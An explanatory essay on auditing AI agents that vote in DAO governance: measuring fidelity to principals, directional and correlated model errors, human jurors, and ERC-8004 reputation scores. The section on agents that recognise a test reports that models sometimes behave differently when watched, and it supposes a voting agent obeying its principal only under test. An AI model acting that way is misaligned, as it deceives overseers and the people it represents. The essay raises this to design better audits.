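An operator with many principals can collect answers faster by asking 73 of them about the same proposal. This estimates average fidelity on that proposal only, and if almost everyone agrees about it, nearly any agent will pass. Spreading the checks across principals and proposals gives a more useful average, but it still doesn't measure how faithfully the agent votes for Ines.

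Missing answers can distort the result more than a small sample does. Suppose the operator asks 200 principals, 73 reply, and the agents match 95% of those who reply. If the agents match only 80% of the 127 who don't, overall fidelity is about 85.5%. Principals who don't reply may well have worse agents, since people who ignore a question about their agent may also have set it up in a hurry. After voting closes, someone other than the operator should choose which votes to check.

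Overrides are easier to collect. Event Horizon (2024) gives its users AI agents that vote with pooled tokens. Users can preview an agent's vote and tell it in chat to vote differently. An override is good evidence that the agent would not have voted as the user wanted, but the lack of one is poor evidence that they agree, because the user may never have looked at the vote.

Suppose an agent votes against Ines's wishes on 20 of 100 proposals, and she opens ten of the previews at random. She will find and correct about two mistakes. An operator who counts the other 98 votes as approved will report 98% fidelity, when the true figure is 80%. The auditor can largely fix this by counting only the previews Ines opened. Two corrections in ten gives the correct 80%, although ten is a tiny sample. In practice she would probably open the previews that looked important, which might be easier or harder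 for the agent than the rest.

The override also has to work. One Event Horizon user asked on the Arbitrum forum for step-by-step instructions after failing every time they tried to override the agent. The logs may not distinguish users who try to override the agent and fail from users who are content.

### How consistent people are

Ines may answer differently if she is asked about the same proposal again two weeks later, and an agent can't match both answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that researchers therefore often divide an agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency. A score of 1.0 then means that the agent predicts the person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers do.

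Adjusting for people's own consistency makes a large difference. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes agents built from Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 responses from each person. The agents predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, about 87.7% of the human benchmark, so the people must have repeated only about 82% of their own answers. In 2024, Park and colleagues built agents from interviews and surveys and tested them on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Those agents matched participants' answers 86% as consistently as the participants matched their own.

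The true ceiling is a little higher than the person's consistency. Suppose Ines has a settled leaning on every yes-or-no proposal but departs from it one time in ten, because she misreads something or is in a bad mood. Two of her answers agree if she follows her leaning both times or departs from it both times:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

No agent can predict the random departures, so an agent that knew her leanings perfectly would match 90% of her answers. Its adjusted score would be 0.90 / 0.82, or 1.10.

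On the same assumptions, 95% fidelity is possible only for a principal who repeats at least 90.5% of her own answers. An auditor can measure her consistency by asking some spot-check questions twice. If the second time comes too soon, she may remember her first answer, and if it comes too late, she may have changed her mind for good reasons. The figures above come from surveys, and people may well be less consistent about an obscure change to a lending protocol than about questions they have considered for years.

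### Continued use as evidence of satisfaction

Event Horizon suggested two ways to tell whether its agents were representing people well. It could follow up with users after votes, as a spot check, and it could look at how many users kept their agents, since "there is an assumption that the user is satisfied" if the agent continues to operate.

Users can correct an agent by talking to it, and they can stop using it if a vote annoys them. Economists often infer what people want from what they keep buying, and a service that badly misrepresented everyone would presumably lose the users who noticed.

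But inattentive users also continue, and an agent makes inattention easy. Event Horizon described a set-up that took under two minutes, after which agents would "continue to vote in perpetuity". Its users received their voting power for free, so they paid no fee that might have prompted them to leave after a bad vote. They would also learn how their agents behaved partly from reports the agents wrote.

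Suppose 1,000 people have agents, 600 of them never check theirs, and 30% of the agents in each group are unfaithful. Among the 400 people who check, 120 have an unfaithful agent, and 108 of them leave. The operator can report that 89% of users stayed, and the figure would have been 100% if nobody had checked. But 192 of the 892 who stayed, more than one in five, have an agent that doesn't vote as they would.

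Even when people pay attention, their satisfaction with an agent can depend on more than its fidelity. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants rated taking part in the discussion themselves at 7.6 out of 10, being represented by an agent at 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI at 6.1. They generally thought that their agent had represented them accurately, and their ratings of its accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between speaking for themselves and being represented. One participant complained of having no agency, and another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

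Retention would be more informative if the operator reported it separately for users who had recently read how their agent voted. A sudden fall in retention after one controversial vote would also be worth investigating.

### A thousand agents or ten voters

Event Horizon argued that 1,000 agents representing their users with 95% accuracy were clearly better than ten people voting for themselves with perfect accuracy. A later post made the same case with 10,000 agents at 90%. Both accuracy figures were illustrative, not measured.

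The arithmetic supports the claim if the errors are independent. Suppose 480 of 1,000 principals favour a proposal and 520 oppose it. If each agent has a 5% chance of error, about 24 supporters' agents will vote no and about 26 opponents' agents will vote yes. The errors nearly cancel, so the expected count is 482 to 518. Random variation would give the wrong side a majority less than 1% of the time.

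Ten people drawn at random from the same 1,000 would do much worse. They would produce a majority against the proposal about 43% of the time, a tie 24% and a majority in favour 33%. The ten people who turn up to vote are also not a random sample.

Now suppose all 50 errors are opponents' agents voting yes. The count becomes 530 to 470, and the proposal passes against the wishes of the majority, though fidelity is still 95%. The proposal would also pass, by 502 to 498, with 36 mistaken yes votes and 14 mistaken no votes.

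In general, if p is the share of principals in favour, s is the share of supporters whose agents wrongly vote no, and r is the share of opponents whose agents wrongly vote yes, the agents' share in favour is

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r

When s and r are equal, the agents' result moves towards an even split but, on average, stays on the correct side as long as the error rate is below 50%. When s and r differ, the result shifts in one direction, and adding more agents makes the wrong result more certain. With 1,000 or 10,000 agents, this shift is a bigger problem than chance.

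Agents' voting errors are likely to lean in one direction, because agents that run on the same model share its biases, and one badly worded line in a template could affect every principal who used it. For example, agents inclined to approve well-written proposals would mostly err by voting yes. An auditor should therefore publish separate rates for mistaken yes votes and mistaken no votes, weighted by voting power. This takes more checks than estimating a single error rate, because only answers from principals who oppose a proposal can reveal mistaken yes votes.

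Event Horizon's comparison also assumes that people contribute only votes. Ten people who read a loan proposal may notice that the borrower has published no accounts and tell the forum, but 1,000 agents that faithfully copy their principals' first impressions would miss it.

### Experiments on predicting political choices

The clearest measurements of directional error come from elections, where researchers can compare a model's predictions with people's reported votes. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, a German study from November 2026, reports that a language model given people's views recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample. An expert model that weighted issues by their importance to the voter recommended the party to 20%, and 15% reported voting for it. People vote for reasons other than policy, so some gap between advice and behaviour is reasonable. But an agent that cast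 the language model's recommendations as votes would have nearly doubled the AfD's share among the sample.

In October 2026, Qi and colleagues tested how well language models predicted votes in three US presidential elections, using respondents to a national survey who had reported voting for one of the two main candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B received each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. For 5,141 voters in 2020, Claude predicted 84.8% of votes correctly and Llama 85.8%. These results are less impressive than they look, because ideology alone strongly predicts whether someone votes for a Democrat or a Republican.

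Claude's predicted Democratic share was never more than 3.1 points from the reported share overall, but its errors for particular groups were much larger. The table shows the predicted share minus the reported share, in percentage points.

| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| At most a high school education | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |

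The model exaggerated a real gap between men and women, making it about three times as wide as it was. The errors ran in opposite directions, so they cancelled out in the total. A DAO that compared only its agents' overall result with a poll would miss such errors for the same reason.

Running the model several times did not help, because Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Changing the information it received sometimes reduced its errors. Without gender in the profile, Claude's largest gender error in 2020 fell from 10.7 to 6.2 points, and without education its largest education error fell from 10.9 to 3.9, with almost no change in accuracy. Leaving out race increased the error for Black voters, whose Democratic share went from within one point of the reported figure to 18.5 points below it.

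An instruction to avoid under-representing the voter's racial community also backfired, raising the error for Native American voters in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points. The group had only 89 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An operator who adds a sentence about fairness to a prompt could easily miss a change like this if average fidelity stays the same. In a DAO, the groups to check might be small holders, software developers or recent members.

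A study can even be designed to produce accurate totals without reliable individual predictions. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) used profiles of 3,880 Czech adults to reconstruct the 2021 parliamentary election. Four OpenAI models estimated each person's chance of voting and the probability that they would choose each party, and the study added up these probabilities. The totals came close to the official results, even though one model gave 61% of respondents no chance of having voted. Neruda and colleagues say they do not assume that the individual predictions are accurate. All four models also had training cutoffs after the election. A study like this offers almost no evidence that an agent voting on Ines's behalf would vote as she would.

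Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, proposed a different standard, under which a representative is good if replacing the person with it leads to equally good outcomes for the participants, even if its words differ from the person's. They used discussions among 2,290 people in the UK, in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a joint statement, and each person criticised the draft before the mediator revised it. They trained language models to write these criticisms on people's behalf, then tested the models on people and questions that were not in the training data.

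Untuned models made the outcomes significantly worse, while models trained on the discussions caused little or no loss. The difference in an automated judge's scores was smaller when a model replaced only one person. With the weakest untuned model, the final statements then scored 13% below the best possible result, compared with 30% when it replaced the whole group. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the mediator, which tended to ignore unusual criticisms.

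The same effect would be extreme in a DAO vote. Unless Ines's 60,000 tokens decide the result, an agent that always votes against her wishes would not change the outcome, so it would pass a test based on outcomes. Such a test makes more sense when agents replace many voters at once. Jarrett and colleagues also used another model to estimate how much people would agree with each statement, and they recommend that future studies ask people. They intended their representatives for simulations, not as substitutes for people in real decisions.

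The best baseline comes from a study that Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo first published in 2024, and which Gudiño-Rosero included in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies taken from the two main candidates' programmes. Six language models trained on the choices of half the volunteers, then predicted those of the other half from details such as age, education and political orientation. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

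The study also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing volunteers choosing policies from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. When both policies came from the same candidate, the rule cannot be applied, but the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

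All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education better than those without. The study balanced the groups in the training data, so having more liberal volunteers does not by itself explain the gaps. A DAO could set an equally demanding baseline by testing whether a personal agent predicts its principal's votes better than a one-line rule such as "vote no on anything above $500,000".

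These models are now several generations old, and a current one given a long interview would probably do better. But no operator of AI delegates seems to have published a comparable test that uses real holders and real proposals and breaks down errors by group.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might also vote differently when it suspects that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found some of its own models recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour. The company also thinks models may notice tests more consistently than its researchers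 believe.

This evidence comes from safety evaluations, and nobody appears to have shown that a voting agent behaves this way. Still, a test on past votes would be easy for an agent to recognise, because the proposals are old, the deadlines have passed, and the agent may have no means of casting a vote. An agent that followed Ines's instructions closely in the test could rely more on its own leanings in a live vote. The operator could also use a better model in tests than in live votes, as a dishonest model provider could.

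Checks on live votes are much harder to game, because the agent cannot know when it votes whether anyone will check. It votes on a real proposal as usual. After the poll closes, the auditor draws that vote at random and asks Ines how she would have voted. This protection disappears if the operator announces a trial period, or if the agent can see that Ines has already recorded a parallel vote.

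## Agents that represent a whole community

Ines's agent represents one person, but the DeGov Agent and the delegate that NEAR planned each represent a whole community whose members disagree. An auditor calculates fidelity by comparing the agent's vote with a single vote v, and a community has no such vote until somebody decides how to combine its members' views.

### One vote scored three ways

Suppose a DAO has earned $900,000 in fees. It can buy back its own tokens to raise their price, fund grants for developers, or keep the money in reserve. A hundred holders vote with a million tokens between them. The DAO's constitution forbids other spending until the reserve covers 24 months of running costs, and the reserve currently covers 20.

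| Option | Tokens in favour | Holders in favour | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy back tokens | 560,000 | 8 | Forbids |
| Fund grants | 240,000 | 61 | Forbids |
| Keep in reserve | 200,000 | 31 | Requires |

An agent that votes for the reserve matches the constitution but not the majority, whether counted by tokens or by voters. On measures like the two that Capponi and colleagues used for DAO-AI, it would score 20% by tokens and 31% by headcount.

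An average score mostly hides the conflict between the standards. Suppose that all three standards agree on 44 of 50 votes, that each gives a different answer on the other six, and that the agent always follows the constitution. Its fidelity is 100% to the constitution and 88% to each majority. An 88% score looks respectable, but the agent opposed both majorities on all six votes where the standards differed. The DAO should therefore choose a standard before the votes, and the auditor should report the six disputed votes separately.

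An agent that copies the token majority only widens that majority's margin, and here it would side with eight people, even though most DAOs already weight votes by tokens and large holders have the most money at stake. The auditor would also need to know what holders who didn't vote want, since the agent is presumably there to represent them.

Counting people rather than tokens corrects for concentrated wealth. But holders bought their tokens under rules that allocated votes by token, and one person can split a holding among many addresses. An auditor would have to establish that each address belonged to a different person before surveying a sample of holders.

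The constitution is the standard that takes the least work to check, because the auditor doesn't have to poll anyone. But few proposals are covered by a rule as clear as the 24-month reserve, and careful readers can disagree about whether a grant "benefits the ecosystem". The auditor would need to have several people apply the text separately and publish how often they agreed.

Sometimes, whichever option the agent chooses, a majority of holders would prefer a different one. Suppose a third of holders rank the options buyback, grants, reserve; another third rank them grants, reserve, buyback; and the rest rank them reserve, buyback, grants. Two thirds then prefer the buyback to grants, two thirds prefer grants to the reserve, and two thirds prefer the reserve to the buyback.

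### Wishes and interests

An agent that represents a community could add up what members want, by tokens or by headcount, or it could vote for what it judges to be good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* traces the dispute between these two approaches to Edmund Burke, who told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. He also held that a member of Parliament served the whole nation, not just the town that elected him.

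The case for an agent following members' wishes is that they own the treasury and bear the losses. An auditor can also ask them what they want, ideally before the vote and with a published response rate. But copying members' votes is an odd goal when they delegate because they can't judge the matter themselves. If most of the DAO's members can't read a balance sheet, an agent that votes exactly as they would will reproduce their mistakes.

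An agent that serves members' interests can use what it learns from documents nobody else has read. But those interests conflict too. Jansen and Verdot describe a tension in DAOs between speculators who want quick gains and holders who care about the long term. The buyback suits a member who plans to sell next month, while the reserve suits one who plans to stay for years. An auditor would have to name the groups, set a time period for each, and measure results such as token returns or months of funding left.

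The drift towards the model's own views that Fulay and colleagues found in trustee votes was much larger for some groups of invented voters than for others. The trustee mostly changed the votes of those who had disagreed with the model to begin with. On contested issues, the share of Republican profiles' votes that matched the model's default rose from 19% in the delegate role to nearly 62% in the long-term trustee role, while the share for Democratic profiles fell from 92% to 86%. The share rose from 54% to 76% for profiles earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

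Hanna Pitkin, whose *The Concept of Representation* (1967) still shapes the debate, thought that "both sides are right". A representative has to exercise judgement, yet the people represented must in some sense be acting through the representative. She thought the representative should promote their interests while staying responsive to their wishes, so that they don't object to what is done in their name. Their interests and wishes may occasionally diverge, but a serious and persistent conflict means that the representation has failed.

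An auditor could measure this. Suppose an agent goes against the members' majority on ten of 100 votes and publishes its reasons each time. The auditor shows those reasons to a random sample of members. If they accept seven of the ten votes and still object to three, only the three count against the agent. The members should also read the best opposing argument, because a language model can write a persuasive case for a bad vote.

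Accountability, as the political scientist Jane Mansbridge uses the term, includes more than publishing reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes a one-way explanation from an exchange in which both sides ask questions and check whether they still agree. Cybergov's posted rationales are one-way explanations.

### Turning a mandate into a test

A published directive is useful to an auditor only if some votes would break it. Karim summed up the roles of Cybergov's three models as "Polkadot must win", "must thrive" and "must survive us all", and a clever rationale could justify almost any vote under one of these. A commenter on his application suggested a rule that is much easier to test, which was that Cybergov should approve more "BD" (presumably business development) proposals only if all three models agreed, because the network was already funding many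 of them.

Rubrics make vaguer aims checkable by splitting them into criteria. In the one that Jansen and Verdot tested on PowerDAO's votes, an option's total is the sum of its scores e, each multiplied by the weight w of its criterion:

S(option) = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ

The table applies this to the $900,000, with three sets of weights for price, growth and safety. The totals are divided by 100.

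| Option | Price | Growth | Safety | Weights 60/20/20 | Weights 20/50/30 | Weights 10/20/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy back tokens | 80 | 20 | 20 | **56** | 32 | 26 |
| Fund grants | 40 | 90 | 30 | 48 | **62** | 43 |
| Keep in reserve | 40 | 20 | 90 | 46 | 45 | **71** |

Nobody disputes the scores here, but each set of weights produces a different winner. With a rubric, the disagreement is therefore about the weights, where people can at least see it. The choice between counting tokens and counting people also remains. Jansen and Verdot's general formula averages all participants equally, but the first version they propose for DAOs weights each participant's scores by voting power.

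A firm rule such as the 24-month reserve shouldn't be a weighted criterion, because a large enough gain in price could then outweigh it. The agent should first discard any option that breaks the rule, then score the rest.

Jansen and Verdot would also flag scores far from the average, which the DAO could then discount. This might stop someone from swinging the result with extreme scores, but it might also lead the DAO to discount the one reviewer who noticed that a borrower had published no accounts.

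To test the agent's scores, at least two human reviewers should score the same proposals without seeing the agent's answers or each other's. The audit should report how well the reviewers agree on each criterion. If they agree about "growth" only slightly more often than chance, a mismatch between the agent and one reviewer is weak evidence that the agent is wrong.

### Human jurors in Deep Funding

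Deep Funding has tried human review of AI judgements on a larger scale. It divides money among the open-source projects that Ethereum depends on. It follows Buterin's idea of AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. Developers submit AI models that estimate how much each project deserves. Jurors compare a small number of pairs, and Deep Funding uses their answers to choose which models to trust for the rest. A DAO could check a delegate's rubric scores in the same way.

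The blog post *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. When two jurors compared the same pair of major Ethereum projects, they picked the same one 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For pairs of more varied software further down the chain, they agreed 89% of the time. The samples were small (60 and 28 pairs), and the 95% interval for the 63% figure runs from about 51% to 74%.

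These rates limit how well any AI could do, just as Ines's own inconsistency limits her agent. Suppose all jurors tend to favour the same answer on each pair, but each independently departs from it some of the time. Then 63% agreement implies that each juror gives the favoured answer about 76% of the time. An AI that always gave the favoured answer would still disagree with a single juror on about one major-project pair in four. An auditor who counted every disagreement as the AI's error would badly underrate it.

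The post also concludes that jurors who thought for longer did not decide better. The evidence for this is weak, because nobody knew the right answers and the time between votes included time spent typing a reason.

A few extreme answers had a large influence. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing it, and this helped give Solidity roughly a quarter of the funding. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a participant removed one juror's 17 comparisons, 4.2% of the data, and the weights changed by 34% on average. Removing any other juror changed them by less than 6%. A DAO that relies on a small human sample should test how much removing each person changes the results before acting on them.

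*Lessons from Building Verdict* describes a new tool that Allan Niemerg then built for jurors. In the earlier data, jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher, and they overstated the differences roughly threefold. The tool shows an AI-written summary of each project, along with an AI model's choice and its reasons. Jurors liked the summaries, which probably helped them judge unfamiliar projects.

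The suggested answers are a problem if the jurors are supposed to be checking AI. Niemerg based the suggestions on an existing set of estimated weights, and told the language model to depart from them less than 10% of the time. A juror who moves towards the suggestion is partly repeating one model's estimate, and will favour competing models that resemble it. Jurors could record a first answer before seeing the AI's and revise it afterwards. Comparing the two answers would also show how far the suggestion moved them.

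The sample is also no longer random. Jurors choose three projects themselves, can reject others that the tool offers, and can skip comparisons. A committee of three then keeps only the judgements with strong rationales, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. Each step may improve the quality of the answers, but together they mean that the AI's agreement with the remaining judgements doesn't show how far it agrees with jurors in general.

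In the trial run, 30 models competed to predict about 700 comparisons among 45 code repositories, and the money was divided according to the winner's estimates. The organisers' account doesn't give the winner's rate of agreement with jurors. The next round had $350,000 for 98 repositories and had collected about 500 evaluations from 50 people. The organisers planned to end it after GG25, a later funding round, and then publish the evaluations and settle the final shares. Only about 20 jurors had completed the whole process, and Niemerg concluded that motivation was a bigger obstacle than the interface.

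His remedy is to require every funded project to supply a juror. This would bring in people who know the software, but they would have money at stake in the answers.

The critique *Deep Funding* suggests keeping separate sets of weights for developers, funders and users. A funder could then choose one set. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes a similar approach, with decision makers choosing among three proposed allocations instead of accepting the jurors' average. For an AI delegate, the equivalent would be a separate fidelity figure for each group of members.

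### Three models as a jury

Human review is slow, so operators may use several models to check one another. The argument for this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If nine independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 73% of the time. If the judges always give the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many judges there are. If a type of question misleads them so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three independent judges is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

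Even with independent judges, the gain comes entirely from unanimous panels. Three judges who are each right 60% of the time are right 77% of the time when they all agree, but a 2–1 majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one judge. A DAO could reasonably trust a delegate's unanimous votes more than its split ones, provided the models are independent.

A panel can work well even when its members disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers end up on each side in about 61% of cases. They suggest that too little disagreement can be a warning sign of shared errors, once an auditor has allowed for easy questions and differences in accuracy.

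The theorem applies to questions with a right answer, such as whether the reserve covers 24 months. Adding judges can't settle whether the DAO should prefer growth to safety, because that question has no right answer. Cybergov's models also have different instructions, so they aren't really answering the same question, and the two-out-of-three rule works more like a coalition of interests than a jury.

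### How often models share mistakes

Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Among 349 models on a second set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies, so better models may not fix the problem.

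Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, with the majority answer of 100 people as the standard. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, a panel of k models is worth roughly

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ at 0.391, the nine models were worth 2.18. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, when independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

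All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those 319. If their errors were independent, the expected error rate would be about 0.02%.

Choosing models from different companies did not help much. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation. Giving more accurate models more weight closed little of the gap, even though the weights were based on the correct answers.

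Newer models may behave differently, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous enough that people disagreed too. Kohli estimates that panels of people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same tasks. That comparison favours people, because Kohli drew the human answers at random from pooled responses, which removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

If the same correlation held for three models voting on DAO proposals, their votes would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. No one seems to have measured this correlation for AI delegates. An auditor could use Cybergov's published votes to count how often its models agree, but would need questions with known answers to count their shared errors.

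### When many delegates use one model

By the same formula, a thousand delegates with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than three independent votes. This overstates how similarly personal agents would vote, since their principals want different things, but not how similarly they would read the facts.

Suppose agents hold 35% of the voting power in a DAO and people hold the rest, with 39% voting against a harmful proposal and 26% for it. If each agent has an independent 20% chance of misreading the proposal and voting for it, the expected result is 67% against. If all the agents run on one model and it misreads the proposal, the proposal passes with 61%. The average error rate could be the same in both cases, so an auditor who examined the agents one at a time would find no difference between the two cases.

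Shared judgement can also shut people out. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each ranked job applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of them may have been weak candidates. But if one delegate rejects a team for a bad reason, the others may reject it too, even if each delegate has a different name and operator.

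An AI reviewer may miss this too. Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers. It overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the same company.

DAOs could publish how much voting power is held by agents using each underlying model, though operators would need to disclose which model their agents use. An auditor could also give every delegate the same test proposal with a planted flaw, such as a budget that doesn't add up, and total the voting power of the delegates that miss it.

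## How trust scores are calculated and published

A token holder choosing among dozens of delegates needs audit findings in one place and in a comparable form. A trust score turns evidence about an agent's past conduct into a number meant to help people decide how much to rely on the agent. A large public store of such evidence now exists under ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains.

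### Three registries

People from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote the standard, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. They wanted agents from different companies to be able to find and trust one another. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) gives example tasks ranging from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis, none of which involves voting.

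Each registry is a program on the blockchain that keeps a public list. The Identity Registry gives every agent a number and a transferable token, which links to a file with the agent's name, description and service addresses. The Reputation Registry collects ratings from clients, the people or agents that use those services. The Validation Registry is for independent checks. In the version of the standard on Ethereum's website, an agent's owner names a validator and links to the data needed for the check, and the validator answers with a number from 0 to 100. A process audit of a delegate's vote would fit in this registry.

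Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) lists the fields of a feedback record. Xiong, Li and colleagues explain in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) that the contract stores only some of these fields and that the rest appear in its event log.

| Field | Content | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, client and index | Who rated whom, and which of the client's ratings this is | Contract storage |
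| Value and decimals | The rating, for example 9977 with two decimals for 99.77 | Contract storage |
| Two tags | What the number measures, such as uptime | Contract storage |
| Endpoint | The address of the rated service | Event log |
| Link and hash | A longer report, and a way to check that nobody has changed it | Event log |

Programs on a blockchain can read another program's storage but not its event log. A DAO's voting contract could therefore look up a rating but not the evidence for it, which is in a report linked from the log. The report can name the task and include proof of payment, but the registry requires neither, and hardly any clients supply them. A client can revoke a rating, which marks it as revoked without deleting it, and anyone can attach a reply, such as proof of a refund.

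In an earlier version, from 2025, the blockchain recorded only that an agent had allowed a client to rate it, and the client published the rating elsewhere. A later revision stored a score from 0 to 100 but still required the agent's permission. The deployed version accepts almost any number from any address except those of the agent's owner and operators. This prevents an agent from blocking clients who might complain, but it also allows ratings from addresses that have never dealt with the agent.

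The registry has no official score. It offers a function that averages the ratings from the clients a user lists, with the option to include only ratings for one tag. Two DAOs that trust different clients will get different scores for the same agent. De Rossi and colleagues expected outside services to do most of the scoring.

ERC-8004's Identity and Reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, while the standard was still a draft. Other standards already build on it. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a Final standard for verifying agents, lists it as a requirement. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations and 155,300 ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May. Most of the registrations were placeholders, and none of the three chains had a Validation Registry. ASPERN, which sells data about agents, counted 941,317 registrations and 735,701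 ratings on 21 October, but only 22% of the registrations had a readable description file. Each chain keeps its own ratings. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* comes from a developer who runs one agent on three chains, where it has three identities and three separate scores.

### Averages and small numbers of reports

The simplest score is a plain average:

Score = sum of ratings / number of ratings

A simple average ranks an agent with one perfect rating above an agent with 90 good ratings out of 100. This matters because 75,042 of the 93,000 rated agents in ASPERN's count had only one rater.

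If every report is either good or bad, the beta estimate reduces the problem. For r good reports and s bad ones:

Score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula adds one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one, so an agent without reports starts at 0.5. Its score then changes as reports come in. The name refers to the beta distribution, which shows how plausible each possible rate of good reports is if all rates seemed equally likely at the start. The estimate is the average of this distribution, and the last column of the table gives the range containing its middle 95%.

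| Good reports | Plain average | Beta estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.16–0.99 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.59–0.98 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82–0.94 |

The beta estimate ranks the agents sensibly. But a holder who sees only 0.83 and 0.89 can't tell that the first figure is much less certain, so a score should come with its range or at least the number of reports. The ranges also assume that reports are independent. A hundred reports that come from one client or cover nearly identical votes contain much less information than a hundred independent ones.

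The starting point of 0.5 is also a choice. A DAO that believes delegates satisfy their principals nine times out of ten could start new agents at 0.9 by adding nine imaginary good reports and one bad one. The agent with a single report would then score 0.91 and the other two 0.90, putting the newcomer back in first place.

### Older reports

An old report may describe a model that the operator has since replaced. Many scores therefore give a report less weight as it ages. With a half-life of h days, a report that is t days old counts for

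w = 0.5^(t/h)

In the beta estimate, r and s become the sums of these weights. The next table is based on a half-life of 90 days, with all reports arriving on the first day.

| Good reports | First day | After 180 days | After 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

After 360 days, the hundred reports carry as much weight as about six new ones. The agent that earned them ranks below a new agent with nine good reports out of ten. A plain average would not change, because each agent's reports are all the same age and their weights cancel out.

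Decay also helps bad agents. An agent with 10 good reports out of 100 starts at 0.11, but if it stops working for two years, its score rises to 0.44, close to a newcomer's.

A 90-day half-life is short for a DAO, though it may suit a service that handles hundreds of jobs a week. At Arbitrum's July 2026 pace of five votes a month, with one report per vote, a delegate's reports would never add up to much more than the equivalent of about 22 fresh ones, and a perfect record would level off at a score of about 0.96. A DAO with fewer votes would need a longer half-life, which would also keep more evidence about models no longer in use.

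### Weighting raters by their record

Scores can also give more weight to raters who have been right before. *Why Evaluator Accuracy Changes Everything About On-Chain Reputation* describes this method in AgentScore, a rating system in which people stake tokens for or against an agent. If c of a rater's n past judgements were correct, the published steps reduce to

Weight = 1 + (c/n − 0.5) × (1 − e^(−n/5))

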